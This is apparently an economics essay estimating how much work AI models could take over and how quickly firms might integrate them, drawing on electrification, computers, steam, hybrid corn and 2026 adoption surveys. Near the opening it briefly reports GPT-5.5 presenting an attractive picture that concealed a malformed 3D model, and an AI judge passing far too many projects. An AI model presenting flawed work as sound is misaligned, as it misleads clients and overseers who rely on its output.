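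The formula also assumes that the person checking notices every failure. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed, which a client would have discovered only by opening the file. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the human judges did.

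### Tasks where it costs less than it saves

The most detailed study of the third step, which Svanberg and colleagues published in 2024 and Brookings summarises, is about *computer vision*, meaning AI that interprets images. They identified 414 tasks in O\*NET that computer vision could take over and asked people who do those tasks how accurate a system would have to be. They then estimated the cost of building a system that accurate and compared it with the wages a firm pays for the task.

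Brookings gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their work checking the quality of food. A perfect inspection system would save

5 × $48,000 × 6% = $14,400 a year,

which is far less than it would cost. A large industrial bakery might save enough to justify the same system. The size at which the system and the workers cost the same is the *minimum viable scale*.

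Most firms are too small to automate much of their vision work profitably. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of it, and a firm with more than a million employees would still leave 15 percent to people. Measured by pay, only 23 percent of the vision work people do was worth automating at the costs of the time.

Brookings reports that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise linearly, so falling costs help slowly. Some tasks would justify a system costing $100 million, while others would not justify one costing $1,000. Those prices are five tenfold steps apart, so each tenfold fall in cost adds less than 20 percentage points to the share on average. If costs halved every year, a tenfold fall would take a little over three years.

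The result depends most on how many firms share a system. If suppliers served whole industries at competitive prices, 88 percent of vision work, measured by pay, would be worth automating, nearly four times the original estimate.

Language models are already close to that second case. The bakery would have needed one system for inspecting food and another for anything else it wanted to automate. An insurer can use the same language model for letters, spreadsheets and software, and it shares the cost of developing that model with every other customer, so each pays only a tiny part. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, reading 200,000 tokens of documents and writing a 20,000-token report costs $3, less than a few minutes of most professionals' time.

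The costs of fitting AI into each business, which Rivlin called "wrapping", carry over better. OpenAI says Astra can work through the same applications as employees "from day one, without extensive preparation or engineering work". OpenAI is selling the product, and its claim covers only part of the cost. Working through ordinary applications may well save a firm from building special connections, but it doesn't show which of two conflicting customer records is correct. Sorting out such problems may cost a small firm more than automating a small task would ever save, as with the bakery.

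Running costs also become significant when agents work for hours. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an attempt to find the budget above which people become the cheaper option. Six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made very fast. The break-even budgets ranged from nothing to $3,300, above which human experts would have achieved more with the same money. This was one unusually hard problem, and the best models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are no longer the newest. Still, the result shows why the share of work worth giving to AI can be high for routine letters and low for original research.

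### How this compares with actual use

People doing the same task often differ on whether to use AI for it, which suggests that most tasks are not yet close to their ceiling. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports four surveys, run between August 2025 and May 2026, that showed American workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they regularly used generative AI for.

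Bick and colleagues describe the result as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used generative AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks had an adoption rate above 50 percent. The highest rate was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. The rate was zero for driving trucks and for collecting samples from patients. The midpoints of the bands in the researchers' chart of these rates imply that workers regularly used AI for about a fifth of the tasks they did. That figure measures whether workers used AI for a task, not how much they used it.

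Differences between tasks explained only 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker used AI for a given task. Including differences between workers raised this to 44 percent. Some people use AI for nearly everything they can, while others with the same duties hardly use it. Much of the gap between current use and what current models could do is therefore probably due to people and their workplaces, and could close without better models. Some non-users have good reasons, though. They may handle confidential records or have a harder version of the task than their colleagues.

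The surveys also show that exposure scores can greatly overpredict AI use. Bick and colleagues used the most generous of the scores from Eloundou and colleagues to predict what share of people in each occupation would use AI. The prediction was 54 percent for receptionists and 61 percent for insurance claims clerks, but the actual figures were 8 percent and 34 percent. Clerical workers may have less experience with such tools, and they often follow fixed procedures that they have no authority to change. If firms could change the procedures, low use today would be weak evidence of how much of the work AI could do. If privacy law or liability prevents that, some of the exposed work may remain off limits to AI until the rules change.

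The score also underestimated AI use in some occupations. It predicted that 20 percent of construction equipment operators would use AI, but 61 percent said they did. Some of the figures come from as few as 20 people, so this gap may be partly chance. Workers may also have found uses that nobody thought of when rating their tasks.

### A low and a high ceiling

Multiplying one figure for each step gives a rough range:

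| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a model could help with | 41% | 63% |
| Share of those it does reliably enough | 60% | 90% |
| Share of those where it is worth the cost | 60% | 88% |
| Ceiling, as a share of all work | 15% | 50% |

The low case starts with the Harvard and Accenture estimate of 41 percent and counts only work that a manager would accept without edits. For that I use 60 percent, the average for all the models that Mertens and colleagues tested. The best models now do better on that test, but real work is messier than the test was. The worthwhile share is a judgment, because nobody has measured it for language models. It can't be as low as the 23 percent for computer vision, because that would put the ceiling at 5.7 percent (41% × 60% × 23%). Generative AI was already involved in that share of working hours in August 2025, and the number of people using AI at work has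 risen since then.

The high case uses the 63 percent of tasks for which GPT-4 predicted some time savings. It also counts answers that need editing, since this ceiling includes work that AI only assists. In the ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected, about nine in ten answers were useful as written or after edits. The last figure in the high case is the 88 percent that Svanberg and colleagues estimated for vision systems sold to whole industries.

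Both totals use a share of tasks as if it were a share of pay, and both come from multiplying averages, whereas the formula multiplies the factors for each task and then adds the results. If models are most reliable at the tasks that are cheapest to hand over, as seems likely, this method underestimates the true ceiling. The 63 percent may also be out of date, since GPT-4 rated language models' abilities before agents could operate ordinary office software. On the other hand, the high case assumes that nearly every firm, including small firms with unusual work, can buy AI that suits it.

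The ceiling could be below 15 percent or above 50 percent, but those two values are far enough apart to show how much it affects estimates of progress so far. The 5.7 percent of hours measured in August 2025 would be 38 percent of the low ceiling and 11 percent of the high one.

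## Choosing historical comparisons and reading their lags

The ceiling determines how much integration there is to do. To estimate how fast it might happen, people usually turn to history, most often to the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David popularised this comparison in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists at the time were puzzled that a wave of inventions in electronics and communications had coincided with slow productivity growth, and David looked for a precedent in the electric generator. Much of what we know about what happened on the factory floor comes from *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983).

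### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Until late in the nineteenth century, a typical factory had a single source of power, such as a steam engine or a water wheel. It turned a metal shaft about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work could stop in a whole room, and if the engine broke, work could stop throughout the factory.

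Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept all the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. Small steam engines wasted a lot of coal, so a small workshop could often buy electric power for less, and printers liked the clean, steady motion. But the factory was still organised in the same way. Owners already had the shafts and knew their faults, and this way they had to replace only the engine.

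In the 1890s, some firms began dividing their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 workshops. With this *group drive*, a firm could stop one workshop while the others kept running, and could put up buildings that a single long shaft could not easily reach. Firms typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal. But the fuel for generating electricity was usually only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so the saving made little difference to profits.

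The last step was *unit drive*, which gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. In the 1890s, most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines because it required so much motor capacity. A motor that drives a group of machines only has to meet their average load, since they rarely all work at full power together, while a motor that drives one machine must meet that machine's maximum. The total capacity of the individual motors was often five to seven times that of a single group motor.

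The main benefit of unit drive came from rearranging the factory. Factories could place machines in the order materials passed through them and run overhead cranes where the shafts had been. The engineer F. B. Crocker reported in 1901 that factories often produced 20 or 30 percent more after adopting electric drive, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

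Some manufacturers understood the larger benefit by 1901, but the rest took decades to follow. One engineer was still defending group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its old-style shafts until 1962.

The figures below come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982). They measure how much power the engines and motors that drove factory machinery could supply.

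| Year | Total capacity (million horsepower) | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Electric share | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 5.8 | 0.02 | 0.3% | 127 |
| 1899 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 18.6 | 4.6 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 29.4 | 15.6 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 43.2 | 33.8 | 78% | 322 |
| 1939 | 52.1 | 44.8 | 86% | 376 (in 1937) |

Output per hour rose by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, while the electric share doubled. In the 1920s, output per hour rose by 72 percent. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, find a similar jump in *total factor productivity*, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In manufacturing, it grew by 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919, 5.3 percent from 1919 to 1929, and slightly under 2 percent from 1929 to 1937. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry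 groups in the 1920s, which suggests a common cause.

Electricity was probably not the only cause. After 1920, the hourly pay of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, largely because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Employers became more selective and kept their workers longer. Ford's assembly methods were also spreading, with Ford's encouragement. David and Wright think the surge was so large because these changes coincided with electrification and reinforced it.

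The electric share is also an imperfect measure of progress. A factory that replaced one group motor with many small ones might have reported five times as much electric capacity without doing any more work. This probably explains part of the rise from 53 to 78 percent in the 1920s. But factories were also retiring steam engines and other older machines that drove the shafts directly. The capacity of those machines fell from 13.8 to 9.3 million horsepower, which alone would have raised the electric share to about 63 percent.

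### Computers and steam

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This stayed true for almost another decade. David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 3.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3 percent from 1972 to 1988 and only 0.8 percent from 1988 to 1996. Growth picked up from 1997, and when David was writing in January 2000, it had recently returned to about 2 percent for the economy as a whole.

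David gave the same explanation as he had for electricity. An economy needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and regulations to get the full benefit of a general-purpose technology, and he thought these typically took decades to put in place. He saw the pickup as encouraging but too recent to settle the argument.

A simpler explanation is that computers were still a small part of the economy. David cites Daniel Sichel's estimate that hardware and software together added about 0.26 percentage points to annual growth between 1987 and 1993. Even if firms had used them well, a contribution that small would have been easy to miss among the other influences on productivity. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, used the same accounting method to compare computers and communications with steam and electricity, and found that the contribution of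 computers and communications was already relatively large before 1995. If he is right, the paradox arose partly because people expected too much of computers.

Steam took much longer. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, finds that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after James Watt's invention. It fulfilled its potential only after 1850, when high-pressure engines arrived. Much of that century was therefore spent waiting for better engines, so the lag is a poor guide to how long people take to adjust to a machine that has stopped improving.

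### How the same history gives twenty years or forty

An estimate of "about forty years" for electricity or computers depends on when the count starts and stops. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) starts counting at the first usable product. It uses the 1896 power line from Niagara Falls for electricity and the first mass-market personal computers, from 1977, for computers. The table compares these dates with some alternatives.

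| Technology | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in US factories | First motor driving machinery, 1883 | 78% of power capacity, 1929 | 46 |
| | First motor driving machinery, 1883 | Half of power capacity, about 1918 | 35 |
| | Niagara power line, 1896 | Half of power capacity, about 1918 | 22 |
| Computers in the US | Large specialised machines, about 1960 | Productivity growth picks up, 1997 | 37 |
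| | Microprocessor, 1971 | Productivity growth picks up, 1997 | 26 |
| | Mass-market personal computers, 1977 | Half of workers use a computer at work, about 1997 | 20 |
| Steam in Britain | Newcomen's pumping engine, 1712 | Greatest effect on growth, about 1870 | Nearly 160 |
| | Watt's engine, 1769 | Greatest effect on growth, about 1870 | 100 |
| | High-pressure engines, after 1850 | Greatest effect on growth, about 1870 | Up to 20 |

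The dates for half of factory power and half of workers are interpolated between surveys. The table gives no reason to prefer one start date over another, so someone who expects AI to take forty years and someone who expects twenty can both cite electricity as support.

For a freeze in December 2026, the count should start when electricity had spread about as far as AI has now. If electricity's ceiling was the 86 percent of factory power it had reached by 1939, electrification was complete by the 90 percent standard in 1929, when it reached about 77 percent. AI use in August 2025 was 11 percent of the high ceiling estimated earlier, or 38 percent of the low one. Electricity had reached 11 percent of its ceiling by about 1903 and 38 percent by about 1912. Completion took another 26 years from the first date, or 17 from the second.

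| If AI's ceiling is | AI's progress, August 2025 | Electricity was at that stage in | Years from there to 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of work | 11% | About 1903 | 26 |
| 15% of work | 38% | About 1912 | 17 |

Even the longer of these is well short of forty years, and neither assumes that AI will spread faster than electricity did. They are not forecasts, because electric capacity and working hours are different measures. Both measures have the same weakness, which is that they include uses that barely change how work is done. A motor turning old shafts counted in full towards electric capacity, just as an hour in which somebody used a chatbot to tidy up an email counts towards AI use.

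### What larger samples show

We can't tell what is typical from three famous cases. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average (47 in an earlier draft). The lag varied a lot between technologies and between countries.

This *adoption lag* is the time between a technology's invention, anywhere in the world, and its arrival in a particular country. It is often misread as the time an economy needs to absorb the technology. If someone invented a machine in 1900 and Brazil started using it in 1945, Brazil's lag would be 45 years, even if Brazilian firms took another 30 years to use the machine widely.

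The method is easiest to see with telephones. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* plots landline calls, relative to the size of the economy, for six countries including the United States, Japan and Malawi. The curves have roughly the same shape, but the later the technology arrived in a country, the further right its curve is shifted, and the less the country uses it, the further down.

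In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that the adoption lags of rich and poor countries had converged over two centuries, while the levels of use that countries eventually reached had moved further apart. The sample in a 2022 copy of the paper covers 25 major technologies in 139 countries. A passage quoted in the blog post *technologies and their diffusion* (2018) gives an average lag of 42 years and says that countries outside the West used the technologies 47 percent as intensively as Western ones.

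Lags have become shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extended the sample to 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones, and also found that lags had declined, though the average over the two centuries was still 41 years. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that differences between countries narrowed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

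The adoption lag for language models is mostly over. People in most countries could use one within a few years of its invention, so it would be a mistake to add 41 or 45 years to the date of the freeze. The remaining lag is in how intensively people use them, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. Even after a technology has reached every country, some countries can use it half as much as others for a very long time. If the same is true of firms, some of today's light users of AI may already be close to their long-run level of use. The economy could then finish integrating AI without every firm catching up with the leaders.

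Comin and colleagues also found that the spread of technologies doesn't follow a logistic curve when the measure includes how much people use them. The curve suits the share of people who have adopted a technology because that share can't exceed 100 percent, but calls per person can keep rising long after everyone has a telephone. A logistic curve fitted to the share of workers who have tried AI could therefore level off years before firms finish integrating it.

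Another approach is to track how the jobs created by a new technology spread geographically. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) does this using the text of patents, company earnings calls and job advertisements. Two regions of the United States produced most of the important technologies. Hiring started in a few places and took around fifty years to spread fully across the country, with highly skilled jobs spreading most slowly. Those fifty years don't measure how long integration will take, because an insurer in Ohio can use a model fully even if the people who build such systems all live in California.

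### Technologies that spread quickly

Hybrid corn is the classic example of fast adoption. The economist Zvi Griliches showed in 1957 that Iowa farmers went from planting it on about 10% of their corn land to about 90% in roughly four years. A farmer could try the seed in one field, without changing machinery or the yearly work schedule, and compare the harvests in the autumn. Farmers in southern states such as Alabama started much later, partly because breeders had to develop varieties for each region's growing conditions.

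AI adoption has something like both stages. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter is like the Iowa farmer, because nothing else about the job has to change. A firm that can't use a model until someone connects it to the firm's records is more like an Alabama farm before the right seed existed. Once suppliers build that connection for one kind of firm, similar firms might adopt it almost as quickly as Iowa farmers adopted hybrid corn.

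Smartphones spread quickly too. In Pew Research Center surveys, 35 percent of American adults owned one in 2011 and 81 percent in 2019. Internet use at work spread even faster. Esposito and Zhang report that 16 percent of employed Americans used the internet for their jobs in 1997 and 42 percent in 2001. The share was still 42 percent in 2003, although firms were far from finished reorganising around the internet.

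Even electrification was faster in some places. Japan relied entirely on borrowed technology, but by 1930 its factories had moved further towards electric power than American ones, according to David and Wright. Many small Japanese workshops had never had steam engines, so they first mechanised with electric motors. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its factories had essentially caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright think followers moved faster because they could adopt a mature technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. Firms that adopt AI late should have the same advantage, so long as the pioneers' solutions suit them.

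### Testing the comparison with electricity

People choose electricity and steam for comparison because they transformed the economy. Selecting cases this way may distort estimates in both directions. Technologies that require firms to reorganise are more likely to become famous and also take longer to adopt, so famous cases may overstate the usual delay. But a list of successes leaves out technologies that never lived up to expectations, which may make the usual delay look too short.

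General-purpose technology is also a loosely defined category. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a list of 16 such technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet. David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions, and suggest that some of the entries are parts of others. If electricity, mass production and the factory system were partly the same development, the list contains fewer than 16 independent cases to learn from.

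Baily and colleagues class generative AI with the electric generator rather than the light bulb. Bulbs made work safer and easier, but the direct benefit stopped growing once every workplace had them. The benefit of generators and motors kept growing because they led to further inventions and new ways of organising factories. Using a model to tidy up emails is closer to installing bulbs, while rebuilding an insurer's claims process around a model is closer to reorganising a factory around motors. Baily and colleagues add that integrating technologies like the generator has historically taken a long time.

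Would the things that delayed electricity also delay language models? David and Wright say that electrification gained momentum only after 1914–1917, when the price of power fell substantially and large central stations overtook factories' own generators. The shift to central stations required power stations, transmission lines and changes in regulation that let utilities serve whole regions. Manufacturers then had to buy motors and wire their buildings.

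Language models need data centres, but their customers mostly already have the other equipment they need. An office worker can reach a model through an existing computer and internet connection, so electricity is a poor comparison for the part of the delay caused by installing equipment.

Leaving out the years before cheap power shortens the lag considerably. In the United States, about 34 years passed between the first factory motors in 1883 and the arrival of cheap power around 1917. Electricity then took only 12 years to reach 78 percent of factory power, though factories were already about halfway there. Britain had further to go. It set up its Central Electricity Board in 1926, and its factories caught up with American ones around 12 years later. These two cases suggest that once the infrastructure is in place and the best design is known, the remaining changes may take one or two decades.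 This is only a rough guide, partly because the American growth coincided with an investment boom.

The second cause of delay applies more directly to AI. Before the 1920s, it often didn't pay to replace a factory that still worked. An owner has already paid for the old factory, so the relevant comparison is

running cost of the old factory > running cost of the new one + cost of building it.

Suppose the old factory has a running cost of $100 per product, and a new one would have a running cost of $80 but add $30 per product in building costs. The owner should keep the old factory, even though the new one would be better for someone starting from nothing. The owner should build the new one once the old factory wears out or its running cost rises above $110.

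Old software can slow integration in offices as old factories did in manufacturing. A bank's payment system may be decades old and hard for a model to work with, but it does its job, and replacing it would be expensive and risky. If firms don't redesign their processes until they have to replace such systems, integration could be slow even though the models need no new wiring. The wait could be longer than it was for factories, because software doesn't wear out as a steam engine does. But models that write software may make replacement much cheaper. In the example, the owner would replace a working factory as soon as building costs fell below $20 per product.

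New firms don't have this problem, because they have no old system to protect, and their share of the economy grew in the computing era. Esposito and Zhang calculate that by 1998, firms that had entered in 1978 or later accounted for 42 percent of American payroll jobs. An economy can therefore change faster than its established firms do, but on that evidence new firms took twenty years to reach that share of employment.

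### Crawford's decades and Gwern's evening

In October 2024, Tyler Cowen and Dwarkesh Patel debated the speed of AI progress at a conference. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, thought Cowen was right to expect slower change than most people in AI did. He pointed out that Thomas Newcomen's steam engine could pump water out of mines in 1712, but factories didn't widely use steam engines until more than fifty years later, and ships and locomotives didn't use them for about a hundred years. Two hundred years after Newcomen's engine, farmers were still ploughing with horses.

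Crawford attributed the delay mostly to the engines' shortcomings. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, so it was little use for turning machinery. Some early factories used one to pump water uphill and let the water drive a wheel. Engines were also inefficient, and too heavy for most farms until the internal combustion engine arrived. The number of horses rose at first, because goods that arrived by rail still had to be carried by horse from the station to the door. He guessed that the transition to AI would take decades.

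Much of this evidence is irrelevant if AI stops improving. A firm has nothing to gain by waiting for a better model that will never come, and a job that the frozen models are too weak to do doesn't count as unfinished integration. Crawford's other example, electric motors, is more relevant because factories had to reorganise to get the full benefit from them.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the speed of adoption depends on whether AI assists people or replaces them. An artist may spend decades learning to make the most of new software, but the artist's customers can switch to AI as soon as it is good enough. Gwern made that switch himself when he wanted decorative initial letters for his website. He had been asking artists about designs that might have cost thousands of dollars and taken months, but he dropped the search the night the image models Midjourney and DALL-E 3 became good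 enough. He later used AI to make ten letters for a Halloween version of the site, a job he could never have justified paying an artist to do.

His example shows that integration can be immediate when one person pays for the work, judges the result and can use it straight away. It also shows that AI can create new uses, which a list of current tasks would miss. But few office tasks are like this. An insurer can't switch its claims process overnight, because the work passes through several departments and a wrong payment does more harm than an ugly letter.

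Another commenter suggested comparing AI with an educated immigrant, who can look for job openings and be working within weeks or months, but said that AI could not yet do this and would need a new kind of learning algorithm. Agents have improved a lot since 2024 but still lack continual learning, so the comparison only partly fits today's models.

Crawford and Gwern could both be right about different parts of the economy. If so, the slower part largely determines when integration is complete. The invented curve used earlier reaches nine-tenths in year 15. If customers could switch a quarter of the worthwhile work to AI immediately, as Gwern did, and the rest followed that curve, the total would reach nine-tenths in about year 14, when the slower part reached 87 percent. If they could switch half of the work immediately, it would still take almost 13 years.

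## Adjusting the historical lags for the freeze

Steam engines, electric motors and computers all got better or cheaper while they were spreading. A factory owner who bought motors in 1920 rather than 1900 may have spent those twenty years working out how to rearrange the factory, or waiting for cheaper power. The historical lags include both kinds of delay. Under a freeze, firms would still have to learn to use AI, but they would have no better model to wait for.

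That is a reason to shorten the historical lags before applying them to frozen models. But there is also a reason to lengthen them, because earlier technologies gained many of their later users only by improving, which frozen models could not do.

### Waiting for the next model

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in a 1976 article that economists had neglected how buyers expect a technology to change. In *On technological expectations* (1983), a reprint of that article, he points out that behaviour which looks irrational if we assume people expect no change can make sense once we know what they do expect. For example, a firm that turns down a profitable machine may be expecting a better one.

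Suppose it would cost an insurer $100,000 to integrate a model into its claims process. Today's model would save it $40,000 a year, and next year's would save it $60,000 a year. The insurer looks five years ahead and ignores interest.

| Choice | Calculation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and keep today's model | 5 × 40 − 100 | 100 |
| Wait a year for the better model | 4 × 60 − 100 | 140 |
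| Wait a year under a freeze | 4 × 40 − 100 | 60 |
| Adopt now, then upgrade at no cost | 40 + 4 × 60 − 100 | 180 |
| Adopt now, then upgrade and redo all the integration | 40 + 4 × 60 − 200 | 80 |

If the insurer can't carry its integration work over to the new model, it should wait, because waiting earns 140 rather than 100. Under a freeze, it should adopt now, because waiting would only lose it a year's savings.

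Firms would not wait forever even if models kept improving. If each year's model saved 20 more than the last, the insurer would gain 140 by waiting two years (3 × 80 − 100), the same as by waiting one, and only 100 by waiting three (2 × 100 − 100). In this example, expected improvement explains a delay of a year or two, which is short compared with the historical lags.

Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, analysed a firm that expects a series of improvements but doesn't know when they will come. The firm does best to buy once the gap between its own technology and the best available passes a certain threshold. It revises its expectations as time passes without a new improvement, so it may become worthwhile to buy a technology it once turned down, even though that technology is no better than before.

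A freeze would therefore speed up adoption only once firms believed in it. A credible ban on better models would end this kind of waiting almost at once, but if AI companies stopped making progress, firms would take a while to notice. Firms could also believe that progress had stalled when it hadn't. The 2025 Hindustan Times article, which expressed hope that a slowdown would encourage investment, described models as levelling off, but they have improved a great deal since.

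*The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) tested Rosenberg's argument and found empirical support for it. But firms also wait for reasons that a freeze would not remove. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys models in which firms wait because they are unsure whether a technology will be profitable, or because they would rather learn from a competitor's experience than go first. A freeze might help a little here, since a competitor's results would stay relevant for longer if everyone kept using the same language models.

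It can be hard to tell whether companies were waiting for a technology to improve or for their old equipment to wear out. Engineers developed the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, in 1949, but Hoppe notes that the first major American producer did not adopt it until 1964. The furnace accounted for 12 percent of American steel capacity in 1968 and 80 percent in 1980. Hoppe cites Ulrich Doraszelski's suggestion that steelmakers may have been waiting for the technology to become advanced enough. If so, they spent nearly half of the 31 years between 1949 and 1980 waiting for a better furnace. But they may also have been getting the last years of use out of their old furnaces, and a freeze would not have shortened that wait.

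### When integration work becomes obsolete

The insurer's best option is to adopt now and upgrade for nothing, which earns it 180. If it had to redo some of the integration, its gain would be

180 − 100 × share of the work redone.

This is better than waiting if the insurer has to redo less than 40 percent of the work. Expected progress delays adoption only when a new model would make much of the old work useless.

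Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, gives a formal version of this argument. A firm can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. If it deploys now, the quality of its AI next year will be

today's quality + ρ × (next year's quality − today's quality),

where ρ is the share of the improvement that its system can absorb without a new integration project. In one of Tewari's examples, the firm expects next year's models to be 1.8 times as good as today's. If ρ is 0.2, deploying is worth −0.10, waiting 0.01 and a pilot 0.12, so the firm should run a pilot. If ρ is 0.8, deploying is worth 0.36 and the firm should go ahead. The numbers are only illustrative, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI.

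With frozen models, the same formulas give values of −0.25 for deploying, −0.12 for a pilot and 0 for waiting. The firm would give up on AI, because the pilot made sense only as preparation for better models. However, Tewari gives the firm just two periods to recover its costs. A third period would raise the value of deploying to 0.65, and the firm could more safely count on having one if no new model was going to make its system obsolete.

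This longer useful life may matter more than the end of waiting. If the insurer had to rebuild its system every two years, it would spend 100 to save 80, so it would never adopt today's model. If the system lasted ten years, even a use that saved 15 a year would be worthwhile (10 × 15 − 100 = 50). A freeze could therefore raise the ceiling on adoption a little, as well as make adoption happen sooner.

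### What firms are doing in 2026

In October 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47 percent said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the previous year while keeping the application around it. Of these, 70 percent said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 percent said more than a month. Only 13 percent said it took almost no effort. Another question found that 45 percent of this group, or about a fifth of everyone surveyed, had to rework the application because performance had dropped, or went back to the old model.

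PayPal now does less fine-tuning, partly because it has to be redone for each new model, according to the company's head of AI product. In this case, expected progress discourages adaptation that would be worth doing for a permanent model.

Other data suggest that switching is easy. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* describes figures from Vercel, whose software connects developers to many models. Teams took up new models within days of release, and Vercel put a model's "half-life" at about six weeks. The two findings are compatible, because pointing a programmer's coding assistant at a different model takes little work, while an application that customers depend on may have instructions, tools and tests designed around one model. Sudhanshu Bist of the freelance marketplace Upwork similarly told VentureBeat that he would let a different model finish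 a coding challenge but would probably stick to the existing one in a production system.

At large companies, a model may be out of date before anyone starts using it. According to Kiplinger's *Enterprises Don't Refresh Tech Every Six Weeks*, a column by a financial adviser, it can take nine or ten months to go from first evaluation to signed contract, while new models come out every few weeks. Under a freeze, a company would at least end up with the model it had tested, but the legal work would still take nearly 15 weeks of that time, by the column's estimate.

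This is reasonable evidence that firms have to rebuild AI systems because models change. There is much weaker evidence that firms postpone projects to wait for better models. Tewari cites a finding by Priyank Gandhi and co-authors that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after ChatGPT came out, which the researchers attribute partly to the value of waiting. But borrowing also became more expensive for these firms, which could explain some of the cut. *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the interest premium on their bonds rose by nearly 0.08 percentage points, relative to other firms, for each standard deviation of exposure. The researchers attribute the higher premium to uncertainty about what adoption would cost and whether it would succeed, which a freeze alone would not resolve.

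A freeze would leave in place the two obstacles that firms most often blame for stalled AI projects. In a survey by the venture capital firm Madrona, 83 percent of respondents had moved fewer than half of their AI pilots into regular use over the previous year, according to Subscription Insider's *Survey: 77% Reevaluate AI Vendors at Least Every Six Months*. The most common reasons were integration problems, which 55 percent chose, and security, privacy or compliance requirements, which 52 percent chose. Only 27 percent said the technology had not worked as promised.

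To estimate roughly how much time a freeze could save, suppose a team changes models twice a year and spends six weeks on each change. Without those changes, it would have 52 weeks a year for new uses instead of 40, and it would finish a ten-year backlog in 7.7 years. A firm that rarely changes models would save much less. So would any firm under a frontier freeze, because switching to the new, cheaper models would still take work.

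A frontier freeze would not stop price cuts, and expecting them can also make buyers wait. Thoughtworks' *When the best model stops being the best* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. The decline slows from 66 percent a quarter just after a capability first appears to 32 percent two years later. But firms usually pay for AI as they use it, so an insurer that adopts it just before a price cut will pay the lower price from then on. A farmer who bought a tractor just before a price cut had already paid the higher price. So falling prices are a weaker reason to wait than they were with machines, at least when it's easy to switch to the cheaper model.

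### Tractors and the users who came later

In 1920, American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules. By 1960 they had about 3 million, and tractors had taken over most of the work. Economists have often thought this change was too slow. By one estimate, for every corn belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, there was another who should have bought one but hadn't.

Manuelli and Seshadri dispute this in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*. In their model, farmers can rent whatever they need and always choose the most profitable combination of tractors, horses, labour and land. They don't have to learn anything, raise money or overcome old habits. Given the actual wages, prices and quality of tractors, the model still produced a slow, S-shaped spread of tractors close to the real one.

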